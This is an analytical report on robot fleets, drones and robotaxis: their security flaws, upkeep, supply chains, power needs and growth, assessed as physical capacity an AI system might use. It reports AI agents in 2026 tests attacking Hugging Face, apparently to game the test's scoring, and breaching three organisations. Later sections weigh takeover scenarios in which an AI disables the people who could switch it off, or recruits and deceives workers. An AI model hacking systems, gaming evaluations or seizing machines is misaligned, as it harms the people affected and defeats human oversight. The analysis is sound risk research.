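A security flaw can give outsiders control of many machines at once. In February 2026 a software engineer wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he found that he had access to nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). The flaw allowed remote control of the robots and live access to their cameras and microphones. DJI has issued a fix, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor.

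Walking robots have had similar problems. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that a Unitree robot contained a hidden way in. Unitree replied that its newer models, including the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, were more secure and did not have this flaw.

That September, researchers disclosed a different flaw in the Go2, another robot dog and two humanoids. An attacker could use it to take complete control of one robot, and the attack could then spread to others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Nine days later, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon send out an update, as Pandaily reports.

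Nobody has published how many robots had the flaw. By research firms' estimates, Unitree shipped roughly 30,000 robot dogs and humanoids in 2025, but that total includes other models and robots shipped after the disclosure.

### AI agents and physical machines

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

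No agent in these incidents is publicly known to have moved a robot, vehicle or drone. This is only weak evidence that they couldn't have, because METR found that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. The vacuum cleaner case comes closest to an AI reaching a fleet of machines, but a person was in charge and used AI as a programming tool.

### Stopping machines and sending them elsewhere

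| Case | Machines | Effect on their movement | Did anyone give them a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Nearly 1,600 stoppages | Cars waited for answers | Waymo sent cars to park and return to depots |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 cars | Cars stopped in traffic | None reported |
| Melitopol, 2022 | At most 27 farm machines | Harvesters would not start | No |
| DJI home robots, February 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | An outsider could control them | None reported |
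| Unitree robots, September 2025 | Unknown number, four models | An attacker could control them | None reported |

Most of these cases show that a control centre, or a fault in it, can stop many machines. Only Waymo redirected a fleet, and it sent the cars to depots, a trip they make every day. Even so, a person moved the car in roughly one stoppage in 25.

An intruder or an accident is more likely to stop a fleet than to put it to use, because a fleet, like a private car, is easier to stop than to send somewhere.

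Redirection is more common than these cases suggest. Nearly all of them are failures, and engineers design machines to stop when something fails. Warehouses and taxi fleets successfully redirect machines all day, but this doesn't make the news. An AI system that an owner put in charge of assigning tasks would have the same power over the machines as the software it replaced.

### How far the protections hold

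Signed updates keep altered software out of a fleet unless an intruder controls the signing, but signatures usually don't cover ordinary commands such as "drive to this address". A fleet therefore also needs strict checks on who may command its machines. Even a large maker can get these checks wrong, as the DJI case shows.

Keeping machines on a separate network works best when they don't need the outside connection. Ruter could isolate its electric buses because a driver steers them, but a robotaxi needs a link to its company to get passengers and help. A warehouse can keep its robots off the internet, but the local server still commands thousands of them. Isolating robots from the maker's servers also wouldn't stop a flaw that spreads directly between nearby robots.

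Makers can also send an update to a small part of the fleet first and wait for problems. This *staged rollout* is good at catching errors that appear within days, but much less useful for rare conditions. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts, and only a very large one revealed the queue of requests for these checks. Someone who controls the release system can also skip the stages.

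A separate safety controller on the machine can limit its speed or force and stop it before a collision, whatever the central software commands. This is probably the strongest protection against a remote command to hit something, provided that nobody can change the controller's limits remotely. But the controller only checks whether a movement is dangerous, so it wouldn't stop a robotaxi from driving carefully to the wrong address. It can also add to a mass stoppage, because it usually responds to a problem by stopping the machine.

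A physical stop button is the hardest protection to defeat remotely, at least where it cuts motor power directly, as it typically does on an industrial robot. But someone has to be close enough to press it. One worker can stop a robot cell in a second, whereas clearing San Francisco's streets required people at more than 60 places. The button that passengers pressed in Wuhan only called customer service, and nobody on the ground can reach a button on a drone in flight.

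## The people, power and spare parts the machines need

If people stopped attending to these machines, most would stop working within a day because nobody had loaded parts, charged a battery or cleared a jam. Nearly all of those would still be in working order. Wear matters later, after months or years for a robot arm but only weeks for some humanoid hands.

### How long each machine would keep working

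The table gives rough estimates for two cases. In the first, people do nothing for the machines. In the second, other machines do all the loading and charging or refuelling, but nobody clears jams, cleans, calibrates or repairs.

| Machine | Useful work with no attention | With automatic loading and charging, but no repairs | What stops it in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Minutes to a weekend | Weeks to months | A failed sensor, gripper or cable in its cell |
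| Warehouse robot that carries shelves | Minutes | Hours to days | Fallen goods and broken-down robots in the aisles |
| Robotaxi | Up to a day | Days | Open doors, dirty sensors, flat tyres |
| Humanoid | 1.5 to 8 hours | Hours to days | Dropped objects, then worn hands |
| Haul truck | Minutes | About three days | Mechanical faults |
| Drone | 10 to 25 minutes | Weeks to months, from a dock | Worn propellers and batteries |

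Warehouse robots and haul trucks do badly in the first column because they depend on people at the next step. A drive unit can charge itself, but its trips are useless unless someone takes goods off the shelf it brings. A haul truck has fuel for about a day but needs an excavator operator to load it. The three days in the second column come from Caterpillar's benchmark for large mining trucks, which has long been roughly 60 to 80 running hours between repair stops.

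A Waymo in California drives about 168 miles a day. If it uses half a kilowatt-hour per mile, including the power for its computers, it needs 84 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly all of a Jaguar I-Pace's battery. The cars need remote help about once every 206 miles, so without it more than half would get stuck before their batteries ran out.

Large fleets also have stoppages more often than single machines do. An Amazon building has about 3,300 robots on average. If each one broke down or hit a fallen product once in 1,000 hours, staff would have to deal with about three incidents an hour.

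Drones with automated docks are the exception, but such docks are still rare. DJI says one of its docks needs servicing only about every six months, though it can't refill a spray tank.

### How often robot arms fail

Robot makers describe reliability by the *mean time between failures*, the total running hours of many machines divided by the number of failures. The Robot Report writes that makers claim anything from 40,000 to 100,000 hours. The figure describes how often robots fail on average, not how long one arm lasts before it wears out, and The Robot Report mocks the conclusion that a new robot will run for 43 years.

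*Keeping a FANUC robot in top-top condition* gives over 80,000 hours for FANUC's robots, and up to 4,000 running hours a year for a robot on two or three shifts. For a plant with 100 such arms:

failures a year = 100 × 4,000 ÷ 80,000 = 5

If all 5.08 million industrial robots ran that much and were that reliable, about 700 would fail every day.

The rest of the cell fails more often than the arm because it has many parts, and a fault in any of them can stop the cell. Suppose a cell has a total of twenty sensors, valves, cables and grippers, each with a mean time between failures of 40,000 hours. Together with the arm, they would stop the cell on average once every 1,950 hours, or about every 12 weeks of non-stop running. Dust, heat or welding spatter could make that interval much shorter.

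Arms also need regular service. Yaskawa's manual for its MH180 arm requires adding grease every 6,000 hours and replacing all of it every 12,000. Someone must also replace a small battery after 36,000 hours or when an alarm appears. In most arms, this battery preserves the record of the joints' positions while the power is off. If it goes flat, a technician may have to recalibrate the arm before it can follow its programs. Mitsubishi Electric's *About Overhaul* recommends a complete overhaul after 24,000 hours, which is six years at 4,000 hours a year.

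FANUC claims that its CRX collaborative robot needs no maintenance on its motors, reducers, sensors, cables or grease for eight years. Yaskawa Motoman's *B.I.G. Thoughts on Zero Maintenance* says it is unrealistic to plan for no maintenance over five to eight years, and suggests that suppliers who promise it may pay for the work themselves. Both companies sell robots, so neither is a neutral source. FANUC's claim is based on accelerated life tests and covers a light arm, so it may well be true of the listed parts, but it doesn't cover the gripper or the rest of the cell.

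No good public figure exists for technicians per hundred robots. The next table gives an estimate based on these intervals and on DENSO Robotics' *Interval and Purposes*, which specifies a daily check by a trained worker. The time each job takes is an assumption.

| Work on 100 arms and their cells | Times a year | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checks | 25,000 | 5 minutes | 2,083 |
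| Scheduled service | 67 | 4 hours | 268 |
| Failures of the arm | 5 | 16 hours | 80 |
| Failures elsewhere in the cell | 200 | 4 hours | 800 |

The total is about 3,200 hours, or two full-time technicians per hundred arms. At that rate the world's industrial robots need around 100,000 technicians, not counting the people who load parts and clear jams. Nearly two thirds of the hours go to daily checks, which a plant could skip for a while without stopping production.

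### Humanoids: batteries and hands

A humanoid on one charge works for less than a shift, or at best for a whole one. The figures below are makers' claims.

| Robot | Time per charge | How it renews its power |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 1.5 hours | Recharges by itself in 9 minutes |
| Atlas | About 4 hours, or 2 under heavy work | Changes its own battery in under 3 minutes |
| Galbot S1 | Up to 8 hours | Changes its own battery |
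| Walker S3 | Not given; 8-hour shifts with battery changes | 30-second battery change |

Agility Robotics' Digit 5 could work almost 22 hours a day. The company's previous model could work at most 16, because it needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work. The Digit figures come from Agility's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, and those for Atlas, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, come from Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026) ("The humanoid robot that needs no humans"). The figures for the other two robots come from Gonzales (2026), *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*, and Faisal (2026), *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*.

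Hands are the weak point of humanoid robots, now that batteries are less of a problem. A manager at a Chinese robot company said in Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* ("The short service life of humanoid robots", 2026) that some hands bought from a supplier broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The supplier, Inspire Robots, called this an extreme case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. The hands cost less than 10,000 yuan ($1,400) a pair.

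Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse-automation company Geek+, gave Yicai a more typical figure. Simple hands with few joints from leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse picking robot grasps 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, so such a hand lasts one to two months.

Robot hands that can move more like human ones may be no more durable. Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a company that makes them, told 每日经济新闻 that they last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial use and cost from over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand. Even if a hand cost only 100,000 yuan and lasted three months, replacing it each time it wore out would cost 400,000 yuan ($56,000) a year, several times a Chinese factory worker's wage. Competition among Chinese suppliers is driving prices down, but Sherri Wang writes in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still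 want proof* (2026) that the makers have yet to show that the hands work reliably at a competitive cost.

According to Dong, two-finger grippers last long enough but can't handle the range of products in a large warehouse. Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise. UBTech's Walker S2 avoids the problem by having a person change its hands between tasks, Jacobs reports. Humanoids' arm and leg joints also need to become more durable, but their makers publish hardly any figures for how long the joints last.

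### The staff of a robotaxi depot

Maintaining robotaxis takes less skill than maintaining robot arms, but it has to be done every day. Depot workers vacuum the cars and plug them in. According to Fortune (2026), Waymo also needs people to change tyres and calibrate sensors, which means measuring exactly where each camera or lidar points. A lidar that has tilted by one degree misplaces a pedestrian 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres.

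Passengers create much of the work at the depots. A depot worker interviewed for *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) had found human faeces on the back seat. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo's handlers in the San Francisco Bay Area are contractors who get a week of training and earn $29 an hour.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at one depot on an October afternoon. If each car needs half an hour of cleaning, charging and checking a day, the depot needs about 20 employees to cover every day of the year, or one for every ten cars. The true number must be higher because this estimate leaves out mechanics. The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car in 2023, including remote assistants, though its service was much smaller and less mature.

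At $29 an hour, half an hour of labour per car each day costs about 60 cents per ride if the car gives 24 rides a day, so Waymo has little reason to build a robot that cleans back seats.

Some cars need human help before they can reach the depot. Waymo's Jaguars can't drive with a door ajar or close it themselves. The newer Ojai vans, about half the cars Herger counted, have powered sliding doors that the van can close. Jacobs, in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*, describes tow-truck drivers who earn $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for towing a car, sometimes because its battery ran flat on the way to a charger. One towing company gets up to three such calls a week. Another says that finding the car can take an hour.

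### What it takes to repair one joint

A welding arm that starts to miss its points by a millimetre or so may have a worn *speed reducer*, the gearbox in each joint that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Yaskawa Motoman's *Getting Proactive with Robot Maintenance* describes how a technician tests for this by putting the arm in a set position and using a dial gauge to measure the *backlash*, the play between the gears. If there is too much, a crew supports the arm with a hoist, replaces the reducer and perhaps the motor, adds grease and calibrates the joint.

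| Part | What it does | Main makers | How concentrated supply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reducer | Slows and strengthens the motor's rotation | Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | High: Nabtesco claims about 60% of the market for medium and large arms |
| Motor | Drives the joint | FANUC and Yaskawa (Japan), Inovance (China) | Moderate |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make the motor small and strong | Many firms in China, a few in Japan | Very high: China makes about 92% |
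| Bearings | Let the joint turn smoothly under load | NSK and THK (Japan), SKF (Sweden), Schaeffler (Germany) | Moderate |
| Chips | Measure the joint's position and control the current | Infineon (Germany), Renesas (Japan), Texas Instruments (United States) | Moderate for the companies, but many rely on factories in Taiwan |

The magnet share comes from a 2023 Aspen Institute report cited by Fortune. Someone repairing a particular arm has less choice than the table suggests, because a reducer or motor usually fits only a few models and the robot's maker sells the spare. A plant that keeps spare reducers and motors can finish the repair in a day or two, but a plant without them has to wait for the maker to supply the part.

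### China's magnet controls

Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence to sell seven rare-earth elements, and magnets that contain them, to any country. The list includes dysprosium and terbium, which keep a motor's magnets from weakening when they get hot. It doesn't include neodymium, the main rare earth in these magnets, so the controls affect high-performance motors most.

Elon Musk told investors that month that the controls had affected Optimus because the actuators in its arms use permanent magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025). Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) forecast weeks of delay. The controls also led Ford to close its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May and Suzuki to pause production of the Swift in Japan. The European car parts association CLEPA said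 in June that China had approved only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications and that some production lines had stopped.

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would also have covered goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) says they applied when Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value. If so, $30 of Chinese magnet material would have been enough for the controls to cover a $30,000 robot arm made in Germany. China suspended these controls in November 2025, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs until 10 January 2027.

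Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) ("China suspends several restrictions on rare-earth exports") reports that the April licensing rules stayed in force. It also reports that China's rare-earth exports rose 75% from September to October 2025, which suggests that exporters were obtaining licences. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and some other materials for chips and weapons to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser as saying that general licensing and a ban on exports to the American military remain in place.

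Export controls limit the production of new machines much more than they shorten the working lives of existing ones. Magnets hardly wear out, and a motor can last for many years. If magnet exports stopped completely, few robot arms would go out of use in the first year, but a company making humanoid robots without a stockpile of magnets would have to stop production within weeks or months.

### Electricity

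The machines use little power compared with what a national grid supplies. If an average robot arm draws one kilowatt and runs 4,000 hours a year, the world's industrial robots use about 20 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1% of the world's electricity. That excludes welding current, compressed air and the rest of the plant. The world's 13,000 or so robotaxis would draw around 45 megawatts on average if they all drove as much as Waymo's cars in California. All 56,000 humanoids shipped so far would draw about 28 megawatts at half a kilowatt each.

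A power cut still stops most of them quickly:

- Robot arms stop at once, and their brakes lock. A factory's backup batteries usually keep its computers running for minutes, and few plants have generators large enough for production.
- Robotaxis can drive on the charge they have. They also need the mobile network, whose masts often have only a few hours of battery. California requires 72 hours of backup, but only in areas with a high risk of wildfire.
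- A drone dock can have a battery of its own. DJI gives about five hours for one model, mainly so that the drone can land safely.
- Diesel haul trucks don't need the grid, but their control room and radio network need power. Many remote mines generate their own from gas or diesel that somebody has to deliver.

The grid also needs people. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls correct small differences, but operators have to respond when a large power station fails. Crews repair lines after storms, and the United States alone has more than 100,000 line workers. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run without staff, but hours to weeks seems a reasonable range, depending on the weather and on which power stations need fuel deliveries. Damage to a large transformer can leave an area short of power for a long time, since a new one often takes two years or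 more to arrive.

An AI system that ran every robot in a factory would therefore still depend on workers at companies it had no connection with.

### Machines that tend machines

Machines have taken over charging more completely than any other part of their upkeep. Warehouse robots have recharged themselves for years, and new humanoids now commonly swap their own batteries. Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) describes the latest. But these robots still need a prepared site. The Walker S2 can change batteries only at compatible stations with standard modules, according to Diario Popular's *Presentaron un robot humanoide capaz de cambiar su batería sin intervención humana* ("A humanoid robot that can change its battery without human help"). Infobae notes that Atlas also needs spare batteries and regular maintenance.

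Machines also do some routine upkeep in factories. At many spot-welding stations, a motorised cutter reshapes the robot arm's worn copper tips, but people still have to supply new tips.

Software can do part of the inspection. FANUC's failure-prediction service warns the plant before a robot part fails, but a person replaces the part. In July 2025 the service had over 40,000 robots connected, less than 1% of the world's industrial robots. Robot dogs with cameras and heat sensors patrol some industrial sites, but they also just report what they find.

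These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that about 5% of the maintenance work on robot arms is automatic. This assumes that ten times as many arms, about 8% of the total, have a prediction service from some maker, and that the service replaces every daily check. Those checks take nearly two thirds of technicians' hours. Better sensors on every arm could raise the automatic share to about 65%. The remaining 35% is work with hands and tools, and robots don't seem to routinely repair other robots in any factory.

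Humanoids might eventually do that work. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that a robot able to assemble copies of itself is less than two years away. Such a robot could presumably also replace a worn joint. But according to the same article, doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once, so one successful demonstration would prove little. The International Federation of Robotics says that humanoids must match industrial standards for durability and maintenance costs to compete with conventional automation.

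A humanoid mechanic would wear out its own hands, but another robot could replace them if hands were as easy to swap as batteries. Zhang's company proposes a hand whose worn tendons take three minutes to replace, a job simple enough that a robot might learn it. Somebody would still have to make the new tendons and recondition the worn hands.

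## How much physical work the machines could do without people

The world's industrial robots, with people to load and repair them, do about as much work as 15 million full-time workers would at the same tasks. That is equivalent to roughly 3% of the manufacturing workforce. Software alone could probably redirect only about a fifth of this work to a new purpose.

### From machines to workers

A *worker-equivalent* is the amount of a given task that one full-time person would do in a year. For any group of machines:

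worker-equivalents = machines × hours each one runs in a year × pace compared with a person ÷ hours a person works in a year

Suppose that each of the 5.08 million robot arms runs for 6,000 hours a year at human pace, and that a full-time person works 2,000 hours:

5.08 million × 6,000 × 1 ÷ 2,000 = 15.2 million

Each arm matches three people at a given task because it works three shifts. A welding arm does the work of three welders, but it can't also sweep the floor or fix a pump, as three people could.

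The average of 6,000 running hours a year is probably too high. A study cited in *Saving Money on Robot Energy Costs*, by the software company RoboDK, assumes 20 hours a day, or about 7,300 a year, but it is about energy use and didn't measure how long robots run. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), which is based on interviews, reports that robots should typically last at least 16,000 running hours and that some last 80,000. Over the 12-year life that the IFR assumes, that is between 1,300 and 6,700 hours a year, so an average of 6,000 would require nearly every arm to last about as long as the longest-lasting ones. FANUC's figure of up to 4,000 hours a year for two or three shifts is more plausible, and it lowers the result to about 10 million workers.

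Nobody has surveyed how fast robot arms work compared with people. Amazon's stowing robot works at 92% of human speed. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), by the robot developer Holiday Robotics, cites a system that averages over 300 picks an hour from a bin, about 40 to 80% of the human rate measured in 2016. But a spot-welding arm is presumably faster than a person using the same heavy tongs.

| | Low | Main calculation | High |
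|---|---|---|---|
| Arms at work | 4.6 million (a tenth stand idle) | 5.08 million | 5.4 million (arms last 14 years) |
| Hours a year | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,300 |
| Pace compared with a person | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours a person works a year | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Workers matched | 1.9 million | 15.2 million | 46 million |

The low and high cases are extreme because they require every input to be off in the same direction. Case studies are a more useful check. The energy consultancy Thunder Said Energy collected more than 20 and found that robots cost an average of $130,000 to deploy and that each $100,000 spent saved one full-time job. That works out to 1.3 jobs per robot, or 6.6 million jobs for the whole stock. The number per robot may be lower than three because many of these robots don't run around the clock, or because people still do part of the job.

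### Compared with everyone who works

Human Resources Online's *Behind the numbers* (2026) reports that the United Nations' International Labour Organization expects 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, to be unemployed in 2026. That implies about 3.6 billion people in work. United Nations statistics from the early 2020s put manufacturing at 13 to 14% of employment, which would be nearly 500 million people.

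The UN's count is well above the 334 million employees implied by the International Federation of Robotics' robot density figure. It also includes self-employed people, such as tailors who work at home, which probably explains much of the gap.

Manual work is much broader than manufacturing. It includes the ILO's occupational groups for farm workers, craft and building workers, machine operators and drivers, and "elementary" jobs such as cleaning and carrying. If these groups make up half of all employment, which is a guess and probably a low one, 1.8 billion people do manual work.

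| Group of workers | People | 15.2 million is |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing employees, implied by robot density | 334 million | 4.6% |
| Everyone in manufacturing | about 490 million | 3.1% |
| Manual workers | about 1.8 billion | 0.8% |
| Everyone with work | about 3.6 billion | 0.4% |

Even the high case of 46 million is less than a tenth of everyone in manufacturing.

### Why "jobs lost per robot" is a different number

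Economists have estimated how many jobs disappear when a company installs a robot, but their figures may not be reliable as worker-equivalents. The best-known estimate comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared 722 areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007 and found that employment fell more where local industries were more exposed to robots. The more exposed areas had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the difference. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

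MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports that each robot replaces 3.3 jobs nationally and 6.6 in the area where it works. The national figure is smaller because robots make goods cheaper, which helps other industries and regions. MIT's Sloan business school puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

Multiplying 3.3 by today's 5.08 million robots gives 16.8 million, which is very close to the main calculation, but only by coincidence. The 3.3 figure measures how employment changes after the whole economy has adjusted. If laid-off welders stop eating out and a restaurant lays off a cook, the cook's job counts as lost, though no robot is cooking. New jobs reduce the loss, such as when a car plant sells more cars and hires more inspectors, even if its robots weld as much as before.

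Results from Germany and Japan make the difference between jobs displaced and physical work done clearer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Dauth and colleagues found each robot in Germany displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but service jobs made up for the loss. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that falling robot prices in Japan between 1978 and 2017 increased both the number of robots and employment. Job displacement in Japan was therefore negative by the economists' measure, even though the robots clearly did physical work.

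*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found that robots had almost no overall effect on employment, though the effect was negative in the United States and in manufacturing. These studies are good evidence of how robots affect the labour market, but they can't show how much work would go undone if the robots stopped.

### Warehouses, taxis and humanoids

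The same calculation works for other machines if their pace reflects the part of the job they do. The pace of the Amazon robots in the table is based on the assumption that ten robots serve one work station, where one person can then pick as much as three could without robots. The pace of the robotaxis is the share of Waymo's California miles driven with a passenger, divided by the same share for human ride-hailing drivers.

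| | Machines | Hours a year | Pace | Workers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 5.08 million | 6,000 | 1 | 15.2 million |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | 1 million | 6,000 | 0.2 | 600,000 |
| Robotaxis | 13,000 | 4,000 | 0.85 | 22,000 |
| Humanoids | 56,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 45,000 |

The last three rows add up to less than 5% of the first. They are also high estimates, because they assume every machine is in full use. If only the 18% of humanoids that go to factories and warehouses do physical work, humanoids match about 8,000 workers.

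Machine tools are missing because the number of people each one matches depends on the tools those people have. A computer-controlled milling machine may match two or three people using hand-operated mills, but many more using hand files. Private cars are missing because nearly all of them still need a driver.

### What remains after three reductions

The 15.2 million figure measures the work that robot arms do for their owners with staff present. How much of that work an AI system could use for its own purposes depends on which products it needs, whether the staff stay, and which arms it can control. The table applies these limits in turn. Apart from the starting figure, its numbers rest more on judgement than on measurement.

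| Workers matched by robot arms | Owner puts AI in charge, same products | Owner puts AI in charge, new products | AI breaks in, new products, staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arms | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Only arms whose set-up suits the task | 15 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| After allowing for loading and repair | 14 million | 2.7 million | 150,000 after a day |
| Only arms that commands can reach | 14 million | 2.7 million | 15,000 after a day |

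A plant that keeps making the same car can use its robot arms as they are set up, but most arms can't work on a new product until somebody changes their tools and fixtures. About 59% of new arms have some kind of gripper. If software alone could switch a third of those to another useful job, and older arms are similar, about a fifth of all arms could change jobs without new tools or fixtures. An owner can raise that share over months by having fitters convert the robots' work cells.

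**Loading and repair.** If one person looks after ten robot arms on each of three shifts, the world's arms need about 1.5 million people, plus the 100,000 technicians estimated earlier. Subtracting these people's labor from the work the arms do still leaves most of it. If the staff leave, only cells with a stock of parts keep running. The table assumes that 5% still run after a day. That would fall to almost nothing within weeks.

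Flexible robots also make more mistakes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* calculates that a robot that succeeds at 95% of its jobs has only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, if each job is independent of the last. At 99%, the chance is 82%. By the same arithmetic, a robot needs to succeed 99.99% of the time to have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 jobs in a row.

A robot that fails at a task can often try again, but a dropped part may also block the next job and so cause further failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* proposes a simulated test of seven factory tasks in which nobody tidies up between jobs. So far its developers have tried it only with scripted movements and have not compared AI models on it, so there is little evidence of how long a robot run by an AI model can keep a workplace in order.

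**Commands.** An owner can connect any arm, if necessary by sending a technician with a cable. The table is based on the assumption that an intruder could reach one arm in ten. This is probably too high, since a link that lets a maker read fault messages may not let anyone send movement commands.

The three shares are probably related, because modern plants are more likely than old ones to have automatic feeding, adaptable grippers and outside connections all at once. Multiplying the shares ignores this, so the last figure in the table could be several times too low. But even 100,000 would be under 1% of the starting figure, and it would last for only a few days.

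Amazon's robots and the robotaxis are much easier to command than robot arms, but each can do only one kind of job. Humanoids should in principle be the best at switching tasks, but they lose the most output when nobody is there to pick up what they drop.

### Would a small amount of work be enough?

Some writers on AI risk think that an AI system would need very little physical capacity to do something decisive, such as disabling the people who could switch it off. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit people, which implies that they would need few robots or none. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently capable AI could order what it needs from laboratories over the internet and get somebody to put it together by paying or tricking them.

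The figures support this argument's claim about recruiting better than its claim about robots. Roughly 4,000 humanoids were sent to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. Running two shifts a day, they could do the work of about 3,200 people, not many more than the 2,500 expected to eventually work at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport. The humanoids are also spread across many buildings, and their hands may last only weeks.

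Hiring people would be far easier. Employing one in every 50,000 of the world's unemployed, about 3,700 people, at $20,000 each would cost $74 million a year. They could travel, open doors and solve small problems without needing a training centre. Waymo already pays tow-truck drivers over $20 to close a car door, so there is a market for very small manual jobs.

A hired person, unlike a robot, can also become suspicious and call the police. A plan that depends on deceiving 3,700 people is probably much more likely to fail than one that depends on deceiving five. The number of machines has no bearing on how long such a secret would last or whether any plan of this size could succeed against resistance.

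A contrary argument is that an industrial economy needs a great deal of human labour just to keep running. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958), the classic statement of this point, argues that no single person could make even a pencil, because it takes loggers, miners, sailors, factory hands and everyone who makes their tools. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect robot-run factories to come later, which is compatible with this argument. If the argument is right, an AI system that got rid of people, or lost their cooperation, would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips.

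The figures strongly support this view for an economy of today's size. If each robot arm did the work of three people, it would take about 160 million arms to match everyone in manufacturing, more than 30 times the number in use. Even then, arms bolted to a factory floor could not repair a power line or unlash a container.

These figures are less conclusive about a smaller economy. An AI system would not need clothes, food or most of the other things that people make for one another. If it needed only a hundredth of today's manual labour, it would need the work of 18 million people, only slightly more than all the machines in the table could do together. The shortfall would then be more in the kinds of machines than in their number, since most of them weld cars or carry shelves. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the smallest economy that could make its own power, chips and spare parts.

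Both views could be correct, because a single decisive act may take days while an economy has to run for years. After such an act, an AI system's need for robots would depend on whether people kept working. If line workers and miners went on doing their jobs for wages, perhaps without knowing who gave the orders, the system would not need robots to replace them. If they refused, most of the machines counted here would probably soon lose power.

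## How fast the machines multiply, compared with computing

At the growth rates of 2025, the world's stock of industrial robots doubles in about eight years and its stock of AI computing power in less than eight months. Both figures come from the same formula:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the growth rate is a yearly fraction, so 9% is 0.09. For the robots, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.086, or about 8 years. The formula assumes constant growth, but the growth of the robot stock has slowed. The International Federation of Robotics says the stock has more than doubled in seven years, which requires average growth of over 10% a year.

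### Doubling times of the machines

The rows for robot dogs, wheeled robots and drones use trends that Denain and Rivière (2026) fitted to yearly production from 2022 to 2025 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* The other rows come from applying the formula to counts from earlier sections.

| | What grew, and when | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Stock, 2025 | 9% a year | 8 years |
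| Industrial robots | Installations, 2025 | 11% a year | 6.6 years |
| Humanoids | Shipments, first half of 2026 | 3.7 to 4 times in a year | 6 months |
| Robot dogs | Production, 2022–2025 | 2.3 times a year | 10 months |
| Robotaxis | Fleets, end of 2025 to autumn 2026 | Roughly doubled | 10–12 months |
| Driverless haul trucks | Stock, July 2025 to July 2026 | 48% a year | 21 months |
| The same, outside China | Stock, July 2025 to July 2026 | 6% a year | 12 years |
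| Drones | Production, 2022–2025 | 29% a year | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | Production, 2022–2025 | 22% a year | 42 months |

Most of the short doubling times are for small fleets. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid trend "probably anomalous" because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They trust the trend for robot dogs more, though their estimate that 81,000 were made in 2025 is over twice Smart Analytics Global's.

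Such growth can slow quickly. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars to 3,067 during 2025, doubling about every six months. In the first ten months of 2026 it added only about 900 to 1,400 more, so its doubling time lengthened to between 18 and 26 months. The world total still doubled because Tesla and the Chinese companies grew faster.

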